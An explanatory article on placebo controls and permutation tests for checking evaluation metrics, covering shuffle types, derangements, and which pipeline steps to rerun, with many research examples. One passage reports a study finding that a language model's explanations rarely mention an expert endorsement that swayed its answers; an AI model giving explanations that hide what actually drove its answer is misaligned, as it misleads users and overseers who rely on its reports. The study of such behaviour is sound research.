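# Placebo controls with shuffled input features for testing evaluation metrics

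## What is a placebo control, and what does it test about a metric?

A placebo control is a second run of an evaluation, on features that cannot carry the signal the evaluator wants to measure. Evaluators usually shuffle the real features to make these, so that each example is evaluated with another example's features. If the metric still shows an effect, something other than the intended signal produced it. Versions of the procedure are used in statistics, economics, genomics and machine learning, under names such as permutation test, negative control and falsification test. The word "placebo" comes from medicine, where it means an inert treatment, but a placebo control for a metric does not involve anyone's beliefs or expectations.

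An evaluation starts with data, a set of examples with an outcome for each, such as patients and their diagnoses. Features are the measurements or other inputs that describe each example. Fitted parts are everything whose settings depend on data, including the classifier and any step that rescales or selects features. A metric then compares predictions with outcomes and yields a score. A good score can have several causes, and you can't tell them apart from the score alone. The features may hold the signal that the evaluator had in mind. Information about the test outcomes may also have slipped into a fitted part (leakage), or features and outcome may both vary with something else, such as the hospital that made the recording (a confound).

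AI models can score well on tests of image interpretation without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The team then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public part of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. Using only cues in the questions and regularities in the benchmark, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison on the held-out part and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

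The score that remained without the image also depended on how the experimenters removed it. When Asadi and colleagues said in the prompt that there was no image and asked for a guess, accuracy dropped markedly. That seems a good reason to swap inputs instead of deleting them. Pairing each question with an image from another question would keep the format the same and break only the link between image and question.

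In a hypothetical case, a classifier predicts an outcome from a few basic facts about each example and gets 60% right on held-out examples, which were not used in training. Adding a set of new features raises held-out accuracy to 72%. A researcher then shuffles the new features among the examples, leaves the basic facts in place, and trains and tests again. Averaged over many shuffles, accuracy is 61%. The metric is the gain in accuracy over the basic facts alone. It is 12 points when each example has its own new features (the real effect) and 1 point when those features are shuffled (the placebo effect).

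That 1 point cannot come from information about the examples in the new features, because the shuffled features no longer describe the examples they are paired with. It more likely comes from the classifier having extra columns to fit, or from a pipeline error. The rest of the gain does depend on pairing the features with the right examples, but it may come from a confound as easily as from the intended signal.

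*AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) describes a similar example, in which a language model assigned survey questions to subdimensions and the researchers checked whether the resulting measures improved predictions outside the fitting sample. One check shuffles the outcomes and reruns the whole analysis, after which improvements should cluster near zero. Another keeps the outcomes and randomizes the model's assignment of questions while preserving its general structure. The stated purpose is to rule out mechanical gains from adding arbitrary predictors.

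### The permutation test

A single shuffle gives a single placebo score, which may be high or low by luck. A permutation test repeats the shuffle many times and compares the real score with the whole collection. Fisher described the idea in 1935, assuming that the statistician would work through every possible ordering, and Dwass examined the use of a random subset in 1957. The steps are these:

1. State the null hypothesis. In the simplest case it is that the features have no connection with the outcome.
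2. Compute the real score, with every example paired with its own features.
3. Shuffle the pairing at random and compute the score again by the same procedure.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are m placebo scores. Their spread is the null distribution.
5. Count b, the number of placebo scores at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + b) / (1 + m).

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis any pairing of features and outcomes is as likely as any other. If that holds, the real pairing is one more random draw, and its score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top b + 1 is therefore (b + 1) / (m + 1), the formula above. In the invented example, if all 999 shuffles gave gains below 12 points, the p-value would be 1/1000.

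Leaving the added 1 out of the formula can cause serious errors. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that genomics papers and software often used b / m instead, which gives a p-value of exactly zero whenever no placebo score reaches the real one. Under the null hypothesis this happens with probability 1 / (m + 1), so someone who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each should expect about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing will remove them.

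With the correct formula, the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) kept the features and the training and test folds unchanged, and shuffled the outcomes among patients 200 times, rerunning all the tuning and fitting each time. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/201, or about 0.005. A p-value at this minimum doesn't show the size of the effect, because a real score gets 1/201 whether it is just above the best placebo score or far above it.

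Rejecting the null hypothesis also does not show which connection between features and outcome produced the score. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) defines a targeted negative control as a test of one specific alternative explanation. In one of its analyses, a pretrained network for brain recordings scored 0.793 at detecting seizures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Label shuffles indicated that this score depended on the labels, but they did not test whether pretraining helped. To test that, Zare ran the same network with random weights, which scored 0.691, and compared the pretrained network with a conventional model on hand-designed features, which scored 0.739. The interval for the gap between the pretrained network and the conventional model ran from −0.36 to 11.22 percentage points, so it included zero. In another analysis,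 a simple classifier could tell perfectly from the networks' outputs which dataset a recording came from, and shuffling the labels lowered the average score to between 0.488 and 0.506. That result would be highly significant in a permutation test, but it should worry clinicians, because a network that picks up the source of a recording may owe its diagnostic score to the source.

Exchangeability can fail in ordinary data. Ten recordings from one patient resemble each other and share a diagnosis, so a shuffle that scatters them produces arrangements that could never have occurred, even if the features had nothing to do with the disease. The test's validity also depends on which shuffles are allowed. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, argued that Phipson and Smyth's proof was incomplete and supplied the missing condition that the shuffles must come from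 a group. A group contains the shuffle that moves nothing, the reverse of each of its shuffles, and the result of applying any two in succession. When the set is not a group, the test can reject a true null hypothesis far too often or far too rarely. Derangements, the shuffles in which no example keeps its own features, do not form a group because they exclude the original arrangement and because two in a row can put an example back where it started. They may still make good placebos, but the proof no longer guarantees a valid p-value.

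### Two shuffles and two null hypotheses

A permutation test can establish different things depending on which relationships in the data the shuffle breaks. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) compares two shuffles suited to different questions about a classifier.

Label permutation shuffles the outcomes among the examples to test the null hypothesis that features and outcomes are independent. It tests whether the classifier has found any real class structure. *Test with permutations the significance of a classification score*, an example in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, demonstrates this on measurements of iris flowers from three species. It retrains a classifier on 1,000 shuffles of the labels, and the accuracy with the real labels is far higher than the accuracies with shuffled labels. When 20 columns of random numbers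 replace the flower measurements, the p-value is large. The documentation cautions that a large p-value can also mean that the classifier failed to use structure that is there.

If all the features of an example move together, shuffling the features is equivalent to shuffling the outcomes, because both pair features with outcomes at random. *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (2026), which follows Ojala and Garriga, describes shuffling the input features while leaving the ratings unchanged, then refers to the same runs as having permuted labels. The choice does matter in the 12-point example, however, because shuffling the outcomes would also break their link with the basic facts, and accuracy would fall to the level of guessing rather than to 61%.

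Feature permutation within classes shuffles each feature separately, and only among examples with the same outcome. Suppose a classifier separates ill from healthy people by two blood markers. After the shuffle, an ill person's two marker values come from different ill people. Each marker alone is as informative about illness as before, but the shuffle removes the way the two vary together within each group. The null hypothesis is that the markers do not vary together within either group.

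Two invented cases show how permuting labels differs from permuting each feature within classes. Suppose first that ill people have both markers high or both low, while healthy people have one high and one low. Neither marker alone predicts illness, but the two together predict it perfectly. Permuting within classes spreads all four combinations over both groups, so the classifier falls to chance and the p-value is small. Suppose instead that each marker tends to be higher in ill people and the two have no further relation. Permuting labels gives a small p-value, because the markers do predict illness. Permuting within classes gives a large one, because the classifier does as well on the permuted data as on the real data. The classifier is still working properly in this case, since it has found real structure in the individual markers.

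In the within-class test, a high placebo score is expected whenever individual features provide most of the predictive power, so it is not a bad sign in itself. It is evidence only against the claim that the classifier uses relations between features.

### Altered outcomes, treatments and populations

Social scientists have developed a broader account of placebo tests for studies that estimate a treatment's effect without a randomized experiment. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (2023), Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe define a placebo test as a check for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold but might be present if they fail in some relevant way. They reviewed 110 such tests in political science journals and sorted them by whether the researcher had altered the outcome, the treatment or the population of the original analysis.

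Their main illustration is a study by Peisakhin and Rozenas of Russian television in Ukraine. Before the 2014 election, districts with better reception of Russian news voted more for pro-Russian parties, but those districts may have leaned towards Russia anyway. The placebo outcomes replaced votes with traits that the broadcasts could not have changed, such as the share of Russian speakers. The placebo treatment replaced the news signal with the signal of Russian sports channels, and the study found no stronger support for pro-Russian parties where sports reception was better. The placebo population was people with satellite television, who did not depend on the local signal, and the study found no relation between the quality of that signal and their support for Russia.

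Eggers and colleagues write an estimate as the sum of the true effect, a bias and sampling error. A good placebo analysis sets the true effect to zero and keeps the bias, so it should differ from the original analysis as little as possible. It is informative only if it is more likely to fail when the assumptions are wrong than when they are right. A test with little statistical power may pass even when the assumptions are wrong.

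In these terms, shuffled features are a placebo treatment. *Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (2025), a study of energy efficiency measures, uses the name for the same procedure. It randomly permuted the treatment variable to make 1,600 placebo datasets and compared its estimate with the resulting distribution. However, one difference between shuffled features and the sports channels seems to me the most important in the comparison.

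A sports transmitter stands in a real place, so any pro-Russian lean around transmitters would affect its signal too. A randomly permuted signal isn't tied to any place, so an ordinary shuffle removes confounds along with the signal. It preserves flaws in the pipeline, such as a tendency to give higher scores when columns are added. In the 12-point example, a placebo effect of 1 point is evidence against the pipeline being the source of the gain, but it doesn't rule out that the new features merely reveal which hospital each patient attended.

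Altering the outcome can expose a problem that shuffling features misses. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) considers cases where the recorded outcome is only a stand-in for the intended one. For example, the British welfare department wanted to predict fraud but used inaccurate claims as its outcome, which mixed fraud with honest error. A model can predict inaccurate claims very well, and lose all its accuracy when the features are shuffled, yet still predict fraud poorly. Coston's test keeps the model and its features fixed and compares its prediction error on acceptable outcomes with its error on an outcome it should not be predicting. In an admissions example, the test established that the model predicted the acceptable outcomes better than it predicted gender, but could not establish the same for race. Control tasks for probes also alter the outcome,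 by training a small classifier to predict arbitrary labels from a network's internal activity.

A null distribution can also come from repeating an analysis on populations that didn't receive the treatment, without any shuffling. Achen and Bartels reported that beach counties in New Jersey turned against Woodrow Wilson in 1916 after a series of shark attacks, with a p-value of 0.01. As Eggers and colleagues recount, Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis on 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks. The estimated effect was significant in 27% of them, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In 32%, the estimate was larger than the one for New Jersey, which gives a p-value of 0.32 when the placebo runs are used as the null distribution. The original calculation had treated counties as independent, but votes in coastal counties often move together.

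### How permutation importance differs

A placebo control is easy to confuse with permutation importance, a more familiar use of shuffled features in machine learning. Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a trained model relies on one feature. In the procedure described in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the analyst computes the model's score s, then shuffles one column of the data and rescores the same model without retraining, K times in total. The feature's importance is s minus the average of the K shuffled scores. In the documentation's example, a model of diabetes progression scores 0.356, and shuffling body mass index lowers the score by 0.176 on average. According to the documentation, the result shows how important a feature is for a particular model and does not reflect the feature's intrinsic predictive value.

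Permutation importance measures how much of the score disappears after shuffling, whereas a placebo control measures how much of the effect remains. A large drop in the score is no evidence that the score is sound. If one feature is a leaked copy of the outcome, a model will rely on it heavily, and shuffling it will produce a very large drop.

The numbers can also differ. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, contrast permutation importance, where the analyst fits the model once and evaluates it twice, with methods that fit another model without the feature. The real effect in the 12-point example compares two fitted models, one with the new features (72% accuracy) and one without them (60%). If the researcher instead kept the 72% model and shuffled the new features only at test time, accuracy might fall to 55%, giving an importance of 17 points. Accuracy can drop below the 60%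 baseline because the model still gives the new features the weight it learned in training, even though their values are now wrong.

Correlated features make permutation importance harder to interpret. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men, for whom there is no data. Hooker and Mentch also simulated an outcome that depended equally on five features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three in random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a larger true coefficient. Linear models kept the correct order. The scikit-learn documentation warns of the opposite error, in which both correlated features look unimportant because the model can still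 get the information from one when the other is shuffled. Which error dominates presumably depends on how the model behaves away from its training data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three fixes that restrict how far shuffling can move a value from plausible combinations of features.

Hooker and Mentch distinguish this "permute-and-predict" approach from shuffling the feature and then training a new model on the shuffled data. The placebo run in the 12-point example trains a new model. Training can reduce the weight on features that no longer help, which is why accuracy in that run is near the 60% baseline rather than below it.

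## What should the shuffle destroy, and what should it keep?

A shuffle can test a rival explanation only if it preserves everything that explanation depends on. If the effect disappears after shuffling, anything the shuffle removed could have been responsible for it. So it helps to choose the rival explanation first, then break only the link between each example and its features.

### Whole rows, separate columns and noise

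The simplest shuffle permutes whole rows of features, so each example gets another example's complete set. This keeps the number of columns, the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns. It breaks the features' link to the outcome and to anything else that stays with the example.

Shuffling the features is equivalent to shuffling the outcomes when nothing else stays with the example. If three people have features a, b, c and outcomes 1, 2, 3, moving the features along by one place gives the pairs b1, c2, a3. Moving the outcomes one place in the opposite direction gives a3, b1, c2, which are the same pairs in another order. Permuting the feature rows by π always gives the same pairs as permuting the outcomes by the inverse of π. Since π and its inverse are equally likely, any score that ignores the order of the examples has the same null distribution either way.

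The equivalence no longer holds when other information stays with each example, like the basic facts in the 12-point example. A date, a patient's identity or a place in the test set can have the same effect. The code for *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation* (2026), a number theory study, shuffles rows of features separately within the fitting, validation, training and test sets, so no row moves from one set to another.

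Permuting each column separately keeps every column's distribution but destroys the correlations between columns, which can change the placebo effect even if no feature carries any signal. Suppose a linear regression has 201 examples and 50 columns, all of them linear combinations of five underlying measurements. If the pairing with the outcomes is random, the regression will on average appear to explain a share r/(n − 1) of the variance in its training data, where n is the number of examples and r is the number of non-redundant columns. Shuffling whole rows keeps r at 5, so the share is 2.5%. Shuffling columns separately removes the redundancy, which raises r to 50 and the share to 25%. The column-shuffled placebo can therefore overfit far more than the real features can, which would make a genuine effect look unimpressive.

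Gaussian noise of the same dimension has the same problem, and it also lacks the skew, repeated values and zeros of real data. It tests only whether adding any extra columns would have produced the effect.

Random replacements can also contain unintended structure. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, studied methods that rank lines of code by how likely they are to contain a bug. For each of 310 bugs, they trained a random forest to tell failing test runs from passing ones using features of the run, such as whether a loop ran or a string was empty. They then weighted each line by the largest importance among the features that mapped to it, and used these weights to adjust an existing ranking. The share of cases with a faulty line in first place rose only from 15.3% to 16.1%.

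The preregistered negative control replaced the learned importances with uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. A line's weight is the maximum importance among its features, and the expected maximum of k such random numbers is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for a line with one feature and about 0.91 for a line with ten. The random weights therefore ranked lines almost exactly by their number of features. The median Spearman correlation between weight and number of features, which equals 1 when the two rankings agree completely, was 0.97 for the random weights and 0.38 for the learned weights.

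Smytzek and Zeller added a second control, which randomly permuted the learned importances among the features of the same bug. This kept the distribution of importances and the mapping from features to lines, and destroyed only the association between each feature and its importance. The results presumably still depend somewhat on the number of features per line, since a line with many features has more chances of getting a large importance.

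The random weights put a faulty line first in 17.3% of cases and the permuted weights in 14.3%. Both controls and the learned weights differed from the unadjusted ranking by less than the margin the study had set in advance. A positive control, which gave the known faulty lines the largest possible weight, reached 49.4%, so the pipeline could have shown an improvement. The choice of control did not change the verdict here, but it easily could have. If the learned weights had reached 17%, they would have scored above the permuted weights but below the random ones, so only the comparison with the permuted weights would have suggested that the forest had learned something useful.

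### Shuffles within groups

Shuffling only within groups preserves whatever differs between the groups. Sometimes the test is invalid without this restriction. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) trains a classifier on batches of simulated data to check Bayesian computations. Examples in a batch are not independent, and permuting labels across batches gave p-values with the wrong distribution under the null hypothesis. Permuting within each batch corrected this. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) restricts the shuffle further. It reassigns its four labels one-to-one within each group of related scenarios, so examples in a group that shared a label still share one afterwards.

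Shuffling within groups can also remove an uninteresting reason for a metric to fall. *Changing Environments, Grounded Decisions* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced SADrive, a dataset for testing whether driving models respond correctly to road conditions. A car's current motion is a good predictor of what it will do in the next two seconds, so almost any metric would fall if a shuffle gave a parked car the response of a fast one. The team therefore sorted test moments by environment and current motion, and shuffled the model's predicted responses only within these groups. This conditional placebo kept each response's changes in speed, sideways position and heading together, so every shuffled response was still one the model had produced.

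Over 1,000 repetitions, the shuffle lowered the average accuracy of steering actions from 81.8% to 53.3%, but that of speed actions only from 54.5% to 45.5%. A response typical of the car's environment and motion therefore seems enough to achieve most of the speed score. About 4% of the responses were in groups too small to shuffle, which may have raised the placebo scores slightly.

Chen and colleagues also ran a control that gave every test moment the same typical response, and the overall accuracy of speed actions rose slightly. The metric compares pairs of moments with matching road conditions. When the two recorded speed actions were the same, the constant response got both right in 81.4% of pairs, compared with 40.9% for the real model. When they differed, the figures were 1.3% and 20.7%. The shuffle cannot reveal that a metric rewards a lack of variety, as this control did, because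 it keeps the variety of the model's responses.

The best groups depend on which explanation is being tested. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning. They inserted each state into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled it by whether the answer was correct. A linear classifier, called a probe, then predicted the label from the state alone, with an AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. But states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might have detected only how early a state came.

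They made two control labellings:

- **Origin control.** All states at the same position in the reasoning get one random label, with the overall success rate preserved. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising positions. It scored 0.615, so the states do reveal something about position.
- **Within-position control.** The real labels are shuffled among states at the same position, so each position keeps its exact success rate. A probe can do well only by predicting those rates. It scored 0.552.

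An ordinary label shuffle would have averaged about 0.5 and hidden the contribution of position. Both controls score far below the probe's 0.84, so position explains little of its success. But neither control preserves differences between questions. If some questions produce successful states throughout, a probe that recognised those questions would beat both controls. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this.

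In time-series data, a shuffle can preserve which person or company has which features and change only their timing. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight placebo shuffles on 31 quarters of records from 2,901 US companies. The metric measured how well a statistical test picked out the financial items that experts thought each corporate action affected directly. The AUROC on the real data was 0.658. Permuting the labels, or exchanging whole companies' histories, gave an average of 0.501. Shifting a company's actions in time, with those at the end wrapping round to the start, gave up to 0.556, which reduced the apparent gain over the placebo from 0.157 to 0.102. Companies that take a given action differ from the others at all times, and a time shift preserves that difference.

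A time shift also has to be long enough to remove the real effect. The test covered effects up to four quarters after each action, so a one-quarter shift preserved much of the real effect, and the AUROC was still between 0.627 and 0.675. With shifts of five to eight quarters, the AUROC fell to between 0.480 and 0.507. Jonnalagedda and colleagues used only shifts of at least five quarters in their main comparison.

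### Derangements

A random permutation leaves one example in place on average, however many examples there are, because each of the n examples has a 1/n chance of keeping its own features. This hardly matters among 10,000 examples, but in groups of four, a quarter of the features stay in place on average. Derangements are therefore most useful for shuffles within small groups. One way to make them is to list the group in some order and shift every row by the same number of places, as Chen and colleagues did.

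Even in a derangement, an example may receive features that suit it as well as its own. If half of the examples are ill and half are healthy, about half will still get features from someone with the same diagnosis. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) measured how much of the link survived this way. In each group of six language model agents, two held the evidence needed for a task, and each agent kept records on itself and its five peers. The control moved every record on a peer to a different peer but left agents' records on themselves in place. Of the 144 records on evidence holders, 47 (32.6%) still belonged to an evidence holder afterwards. The study suggests a follow-up that moves every record on an evidence holder to an agent without evidence.

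Derangements can also be part of training. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) studied a model that completes computer-aided design programs, each with a header stating the design's intent. A model trained on correct headers might do badly with a wrong one because it relies on the header, or because its training included no mismatched headers. The study trained a control model in which every program had another program's header. The control used the same training settings and the same headers, equally often. Mismatched headers were therefore normal in its training data, but there was no consistent relation between headers and programs for it to learn.

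*ReplayLens* (2026), which audits whether AI agents use past outcomes, repeated one of its controls with five derangements to see how much the result depended on the choice of derangement. It found the same direction of effect in every subgroup it reported.

*Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) gives a p-value correction that works for any fixed set of permutations, including sets that don't form a group, such as derangements. The researcher draws one permutation σ₀ from the set, then m more. For each of the m, they undo σ₀ on the real data, apply the new permutation and compute the score. The p-value (1 + b) / (1 + m) is then valid. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) uses this result for shuffles restricted to blocks.

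The correction works because, under the null hypothesis, the real data can be treated as σ₀ applied to some unknown starting arrangement. The m comparisons apply other members of the set to the same arrangement, so the real score is one draw among m + 1. But undoing one derangement and applying another can return an example to its original place, so the corrected comparisons may no longer be derangements. On average, this happens to n/(n − 1) examples, or about one. It seems simpler to use derangements to estimate the size of the placebo effect and ordinary permutations for the p-value.

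### Keeping the fitting procedure

Noise with the right shape may be too weak a control when the researcher fits the thing under test to data. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asked whether a language model that explains an answer reuses whatever caused the answer. In the prompts, an expert endorsed a wrong option. This endorsement strongly influenced the answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the model's internal state that encoded which option the expert had named, then erased that direction and measured how much the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation changed.

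In Llama-3.2-3B, the prediction moved 0.28% as far as it did when the sentence itself named another option. The effect was tiny but clearly above zero. Two nulls tested whether it was specific to the expert's choice:

- **Covariance-matched null.** This is a random direction drawn from Gaussian noise with the same variances and correlations as the internal states. It tests whether erasing any typical direction would have done the same.
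- **Shuffled-label null.** This direction comes from the same fitting procedure on the same data, after a random relabelling of the options for each training item. It tests whether the procedure produces such directions whatever the labels mean.

The real direction beat the covariance-matched null in all three random seeds, and the result would have passed if that had been the only control. But the shuffled-label null reproduced 61–76% of the effect, and the criterion set in advance required the upper confidence bound on this share to be below 50%. The shuffled fit still combines real differences that appear between internal states when the named option changes, so it presumably captures whatever those differences have in common.

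The shuffle did change how options were paired. Relabelling each item separately created many more pairs than occurred in the real data. Eftekharizadeh also checked how much of the internal state each erasure removed, because erasing directions of equal length can remove different amounts. The shuffled-label null removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as the real direction, so the comparison was reasonably fair. The covariance-matched null removed about 1.9 times as much and still had less effect. In a fourth model, a related test that replaced the direction instead of erasing it did pass both nulls, but the real edits were about three and twelve times as large as the placebo edits, which could explain the result.

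### Graded shuffles

A researcher can also shuffle only some of the examples and watch the metric change as the fraction grows. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, did this with a metric for ranking text embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. The metric scores a model by how much its embedding of a text reduces uncertainty about another model's embedding of the same text. Across 11 datasets, its ranking of eight models had an average Spearman correlation of 0.70 with their ranking on labelled tasks. The team then mismatched the two embeddings for a fraction p of the texts and recalculated the ranking. Averaged over the datasets, the correlations were:

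| Fraction shuffled (p) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.34 | −0.42 | −0.37 | −0.40 |

The full shuffle alone would have shown that the metric depends on correct pairing. The curve also shows that a small amount of mismatching ruins the ranking. If a data-handling error had mispaired a tenth of the texts, the metric would have been useless on average. At p = 0.1, the correlation was negative on all six classification and text-similarity datasets but positive on all five retrieval and clustering datasets.

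The curve adds little information if a score is an average over examples and nothing is refitted. The score's expected value at p is then about (1 − p)R + pP, where R is the real score and P the fully shuffled score, so the two ends determine a straight line. A ranking, however, can reverse partway along. If model A leads model B by d on correctly paired texts and trails it by e on mismatched ones, their order reverses at p = d/(d + e), so a reversal at 0.1 means that e is nine times as large as d. The formula is only approximate for FLARE, which takes a median over several comparisons, but it suggests why the ranking was fragile. Six of the eight models scored between 0.17 and 0.20, so their leads were small.

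A ranking with no information should have an average correlation of about zero, so the negative correlations also need explaining. They likely arose because the metric's components were fitted on correct pairs. The better an embedding predicts its partner, the more confident those components' predictions are, and the more a mismatch counts against that embedding. Refitting the components on the shuffled pairs would probably have removed this penalty.

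A graded curve also shows whether an incomplete shuffle matters. In the peer memory study, about a third of the relevant records stayed with evidence holders, which roughly corresponds to p = 0.67. FLARE's average curve is nearly flat beyond p = 0.4, so a shuffle that incomplete would have given much the same result as a full one, though this would not hold for a metric still changing at 0.67. Curves for single datasets are noisier. One classification dataset went from −0.36 to 0.48 and then to −0.48 as p rose from 0.1 to 0.4, which is not surprising with only eight models to rank.

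The last column of this table gives the explanation that becomes implausible when the real effect is well above the placebo effect.

| Construction | What it preserves | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Permute whole rows across all examples | Column distributions, correlations between columns, and the link between other inputs and the outcome | Features of this kind raise the score whichever examples they belong to |
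| Permute each column separately | Each column's own distribution | The number of columns and their individual distributions produce the effect |
| Permute rows within groups | Differences between groups | The features only reveal which group an example belongs to |
| Exchange whole blocks, such as all records of one company | Dependence within each block | Repeated measurements make a chance association look strong |
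| Shift in time, beyond the reach of the test | Which units have which features, and the order within each series | Units with the feature differ from the others at all times |
| Derangement | The same as the row or group shuffle it modifies | The same explanation, without dilution from examples that keep their own features |
| Gaussian noise of the same dimension | The number of columns | Any extra columns would do |
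| Covariance-matched noise | The number of columns, their variances and their correlations | Any input of typical shape would do |
| Permute learned weights among features | The distribution of weights and the mapping from features to results | Any weights with this distribution would do |
| Refit on shuffled labels | The fitting procedure and the data it uses | The procedure produces such an effect whatever the labels mean |

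## Which parts of the pipeline should stay frozen, and which must be rerun?

For each shuffle, a researcher must rerun on the shuffled data every pipeline step that used the link the shuffle breaks. The other steps can stay frozen.

A permutation test treats the real score as one more draw from the null distribution, which is only fair if every score comes from the same procedure. Suppose a researcher tries eight classifiers on the real data, keeps the best and runs only that one on the shuffled data. The real score is then the best of eight attempts, while each placebo score comes from a single attempt, so the real score will tend to be higher even if the features carry no signal. For a fair comparison, the researcher has to try all eight classifiers on every shuffle and keep the best score each time.

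*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) states the rule formally for tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Preprocessing and shared random numbers must be independent of the real labels, given the pooled data. The researcher may choose settings by looking at the pooled data without the labels. The guarantee does not cover settings that favour the real labels, unless the researcher repeats that choice for each shuffle. A frozen approximation can be inaccurate and still leave the test valid, as long as it ignores the labels and is the same in every run.

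| Component | Freeze it if | Rerun it if |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | It never saw the outcomes in this dataset | The researcher fine-tuned it on them (restart from the original weights each time) |
| Normalisation | It uses only feature values, and the shuffle moves the outcomes | It uses outcomes, or the shuffle moves features between training and test sets |
| Data split | It ignores whatever the shuffle moves | It balances the folds on whatever the shuffle moves |
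| Feature selection | The list comes from other data or earlier research | It ranks features by their relation to the outcomes |
| Hyperparameters | The researcher fixed them beforehand or tuned them on separate data | The researcher tuned them on these outcomes |
| Choice of layer | The researcher named the layer beforehand | The researcher picked the layer with the best score |
| Decision threshold | It is a preset number, such as 0.5 | It depends on the outcomes or the predictions |
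| Prediction head | The claim is about this particular trained head | The claim is that the features improve prediction |
| Scoring code | It only compares predictions with outcomes | It also fits something, such as a recalibration of the predictions |
| Random seeds | The same rule for seeds covers real and placebo runs | The researcher picked the seed that gave the best real score |

Freezing the encoder usually saves the most computation. The researcher can encode each example once and shuffle the resulting vectors, as long as the encoder processes the shuffled input on its own. A vision-language model processes a question and an image together, so the researcher must rerun it on every mismatched pair.

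In the pseudocode below, everything that uses outcomes is inside one function, and the real and placebo runs both call it:

```
fix in advance: encoder, candidate models, selection rule,
                metric, rule for seeds, number of shuffles m

evaluate(features, other_inputs, outcomes):
    build the folds
    for each fold:
        using the training part only:
            fit the scaler
            choose features, layer and hyperparameters
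            fit the head and set the threshold
        predict the held-out part
    return metric(held-out predictions, outcomes)

Z = encoder(raw inputs)                  # once
real = evaluate(Z, other_inputs, outcomes)
for k = 1 to m:
    Z_k = Z with its rows shuffled among the examples
    placebo[k] = evaluate(Z_k, other_inputs, outcomes)
p = (1 + number of placebo scores >= real) / (1 + m)
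```

If people contribute several records each, the shuffle moves all of a person's records together.

### Repeating the search for the best model

In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) measured how leaving model selection out of the shuffles affects the false positive rate. The simulated studies had 40 participants with many correlated records each, and the features had no relation to the outcome. With only one candidate pipeline, the test gave false positives in 6.7% of simulations at a nominal 5% level. With eight candidates, the rate was 24% when the selected pipeline stayed frozen and 4% when every shuffle repeated the search. Alve ran only 25 to 30 simulations per setting, so the difference is about six false positives against one.

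Alve then compared the two versions on real wrist-movement recordings from 55 people, 23 of whom had depression. The AUROC was 0.928. On the same 23 label permutations, Alve either refitted one prespecified pipeline or repeated the choice among eight. Repeating the choice raised the mean of the null distribution by 0.044 (95% interval 0.022 to 0.068) and its 95th percentile from 0.676 to 0.715. The p-value was 0.042 with both versions.

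The unchanged p-value is weak evidence that repeating the search is unnecessary, because 0.042 (1/24) is the smallest p-value that 23 shuffles can give. A study with a real AUROC of 0.70 would have fallen between the 95th percentiles of the two null distributions. But the 95th percentile of 23 scores depends on the highest few, and Alve says the shift in that percentile needs confirmation with at least 999 shuffles.

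The higher mean is also hard to interpret. Alve's search used only the training part of each fold, so the search should not raise the average held-out score when there is nothing to find. Alve suggests the higher mean could be an artefact of pooling scores from different kinds of model. The figures don't quite agree either, since the paper's table lists the two means as 0.502 and 0.564, a difference of 0.062.

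Even the random seed can be part of the search. In Alve's second dataset, phone records from 38 students, changing only the seed for the folds moved the AUROC between roughly 0.62 and 0.82. Someone who tried several seeds and reported the best result would have to do the same in every shuffle. A program can't repeat informal choices, such as redesigning the pipeline after seeing early results, so for these Alve recommends preregistration or a new group of participants.

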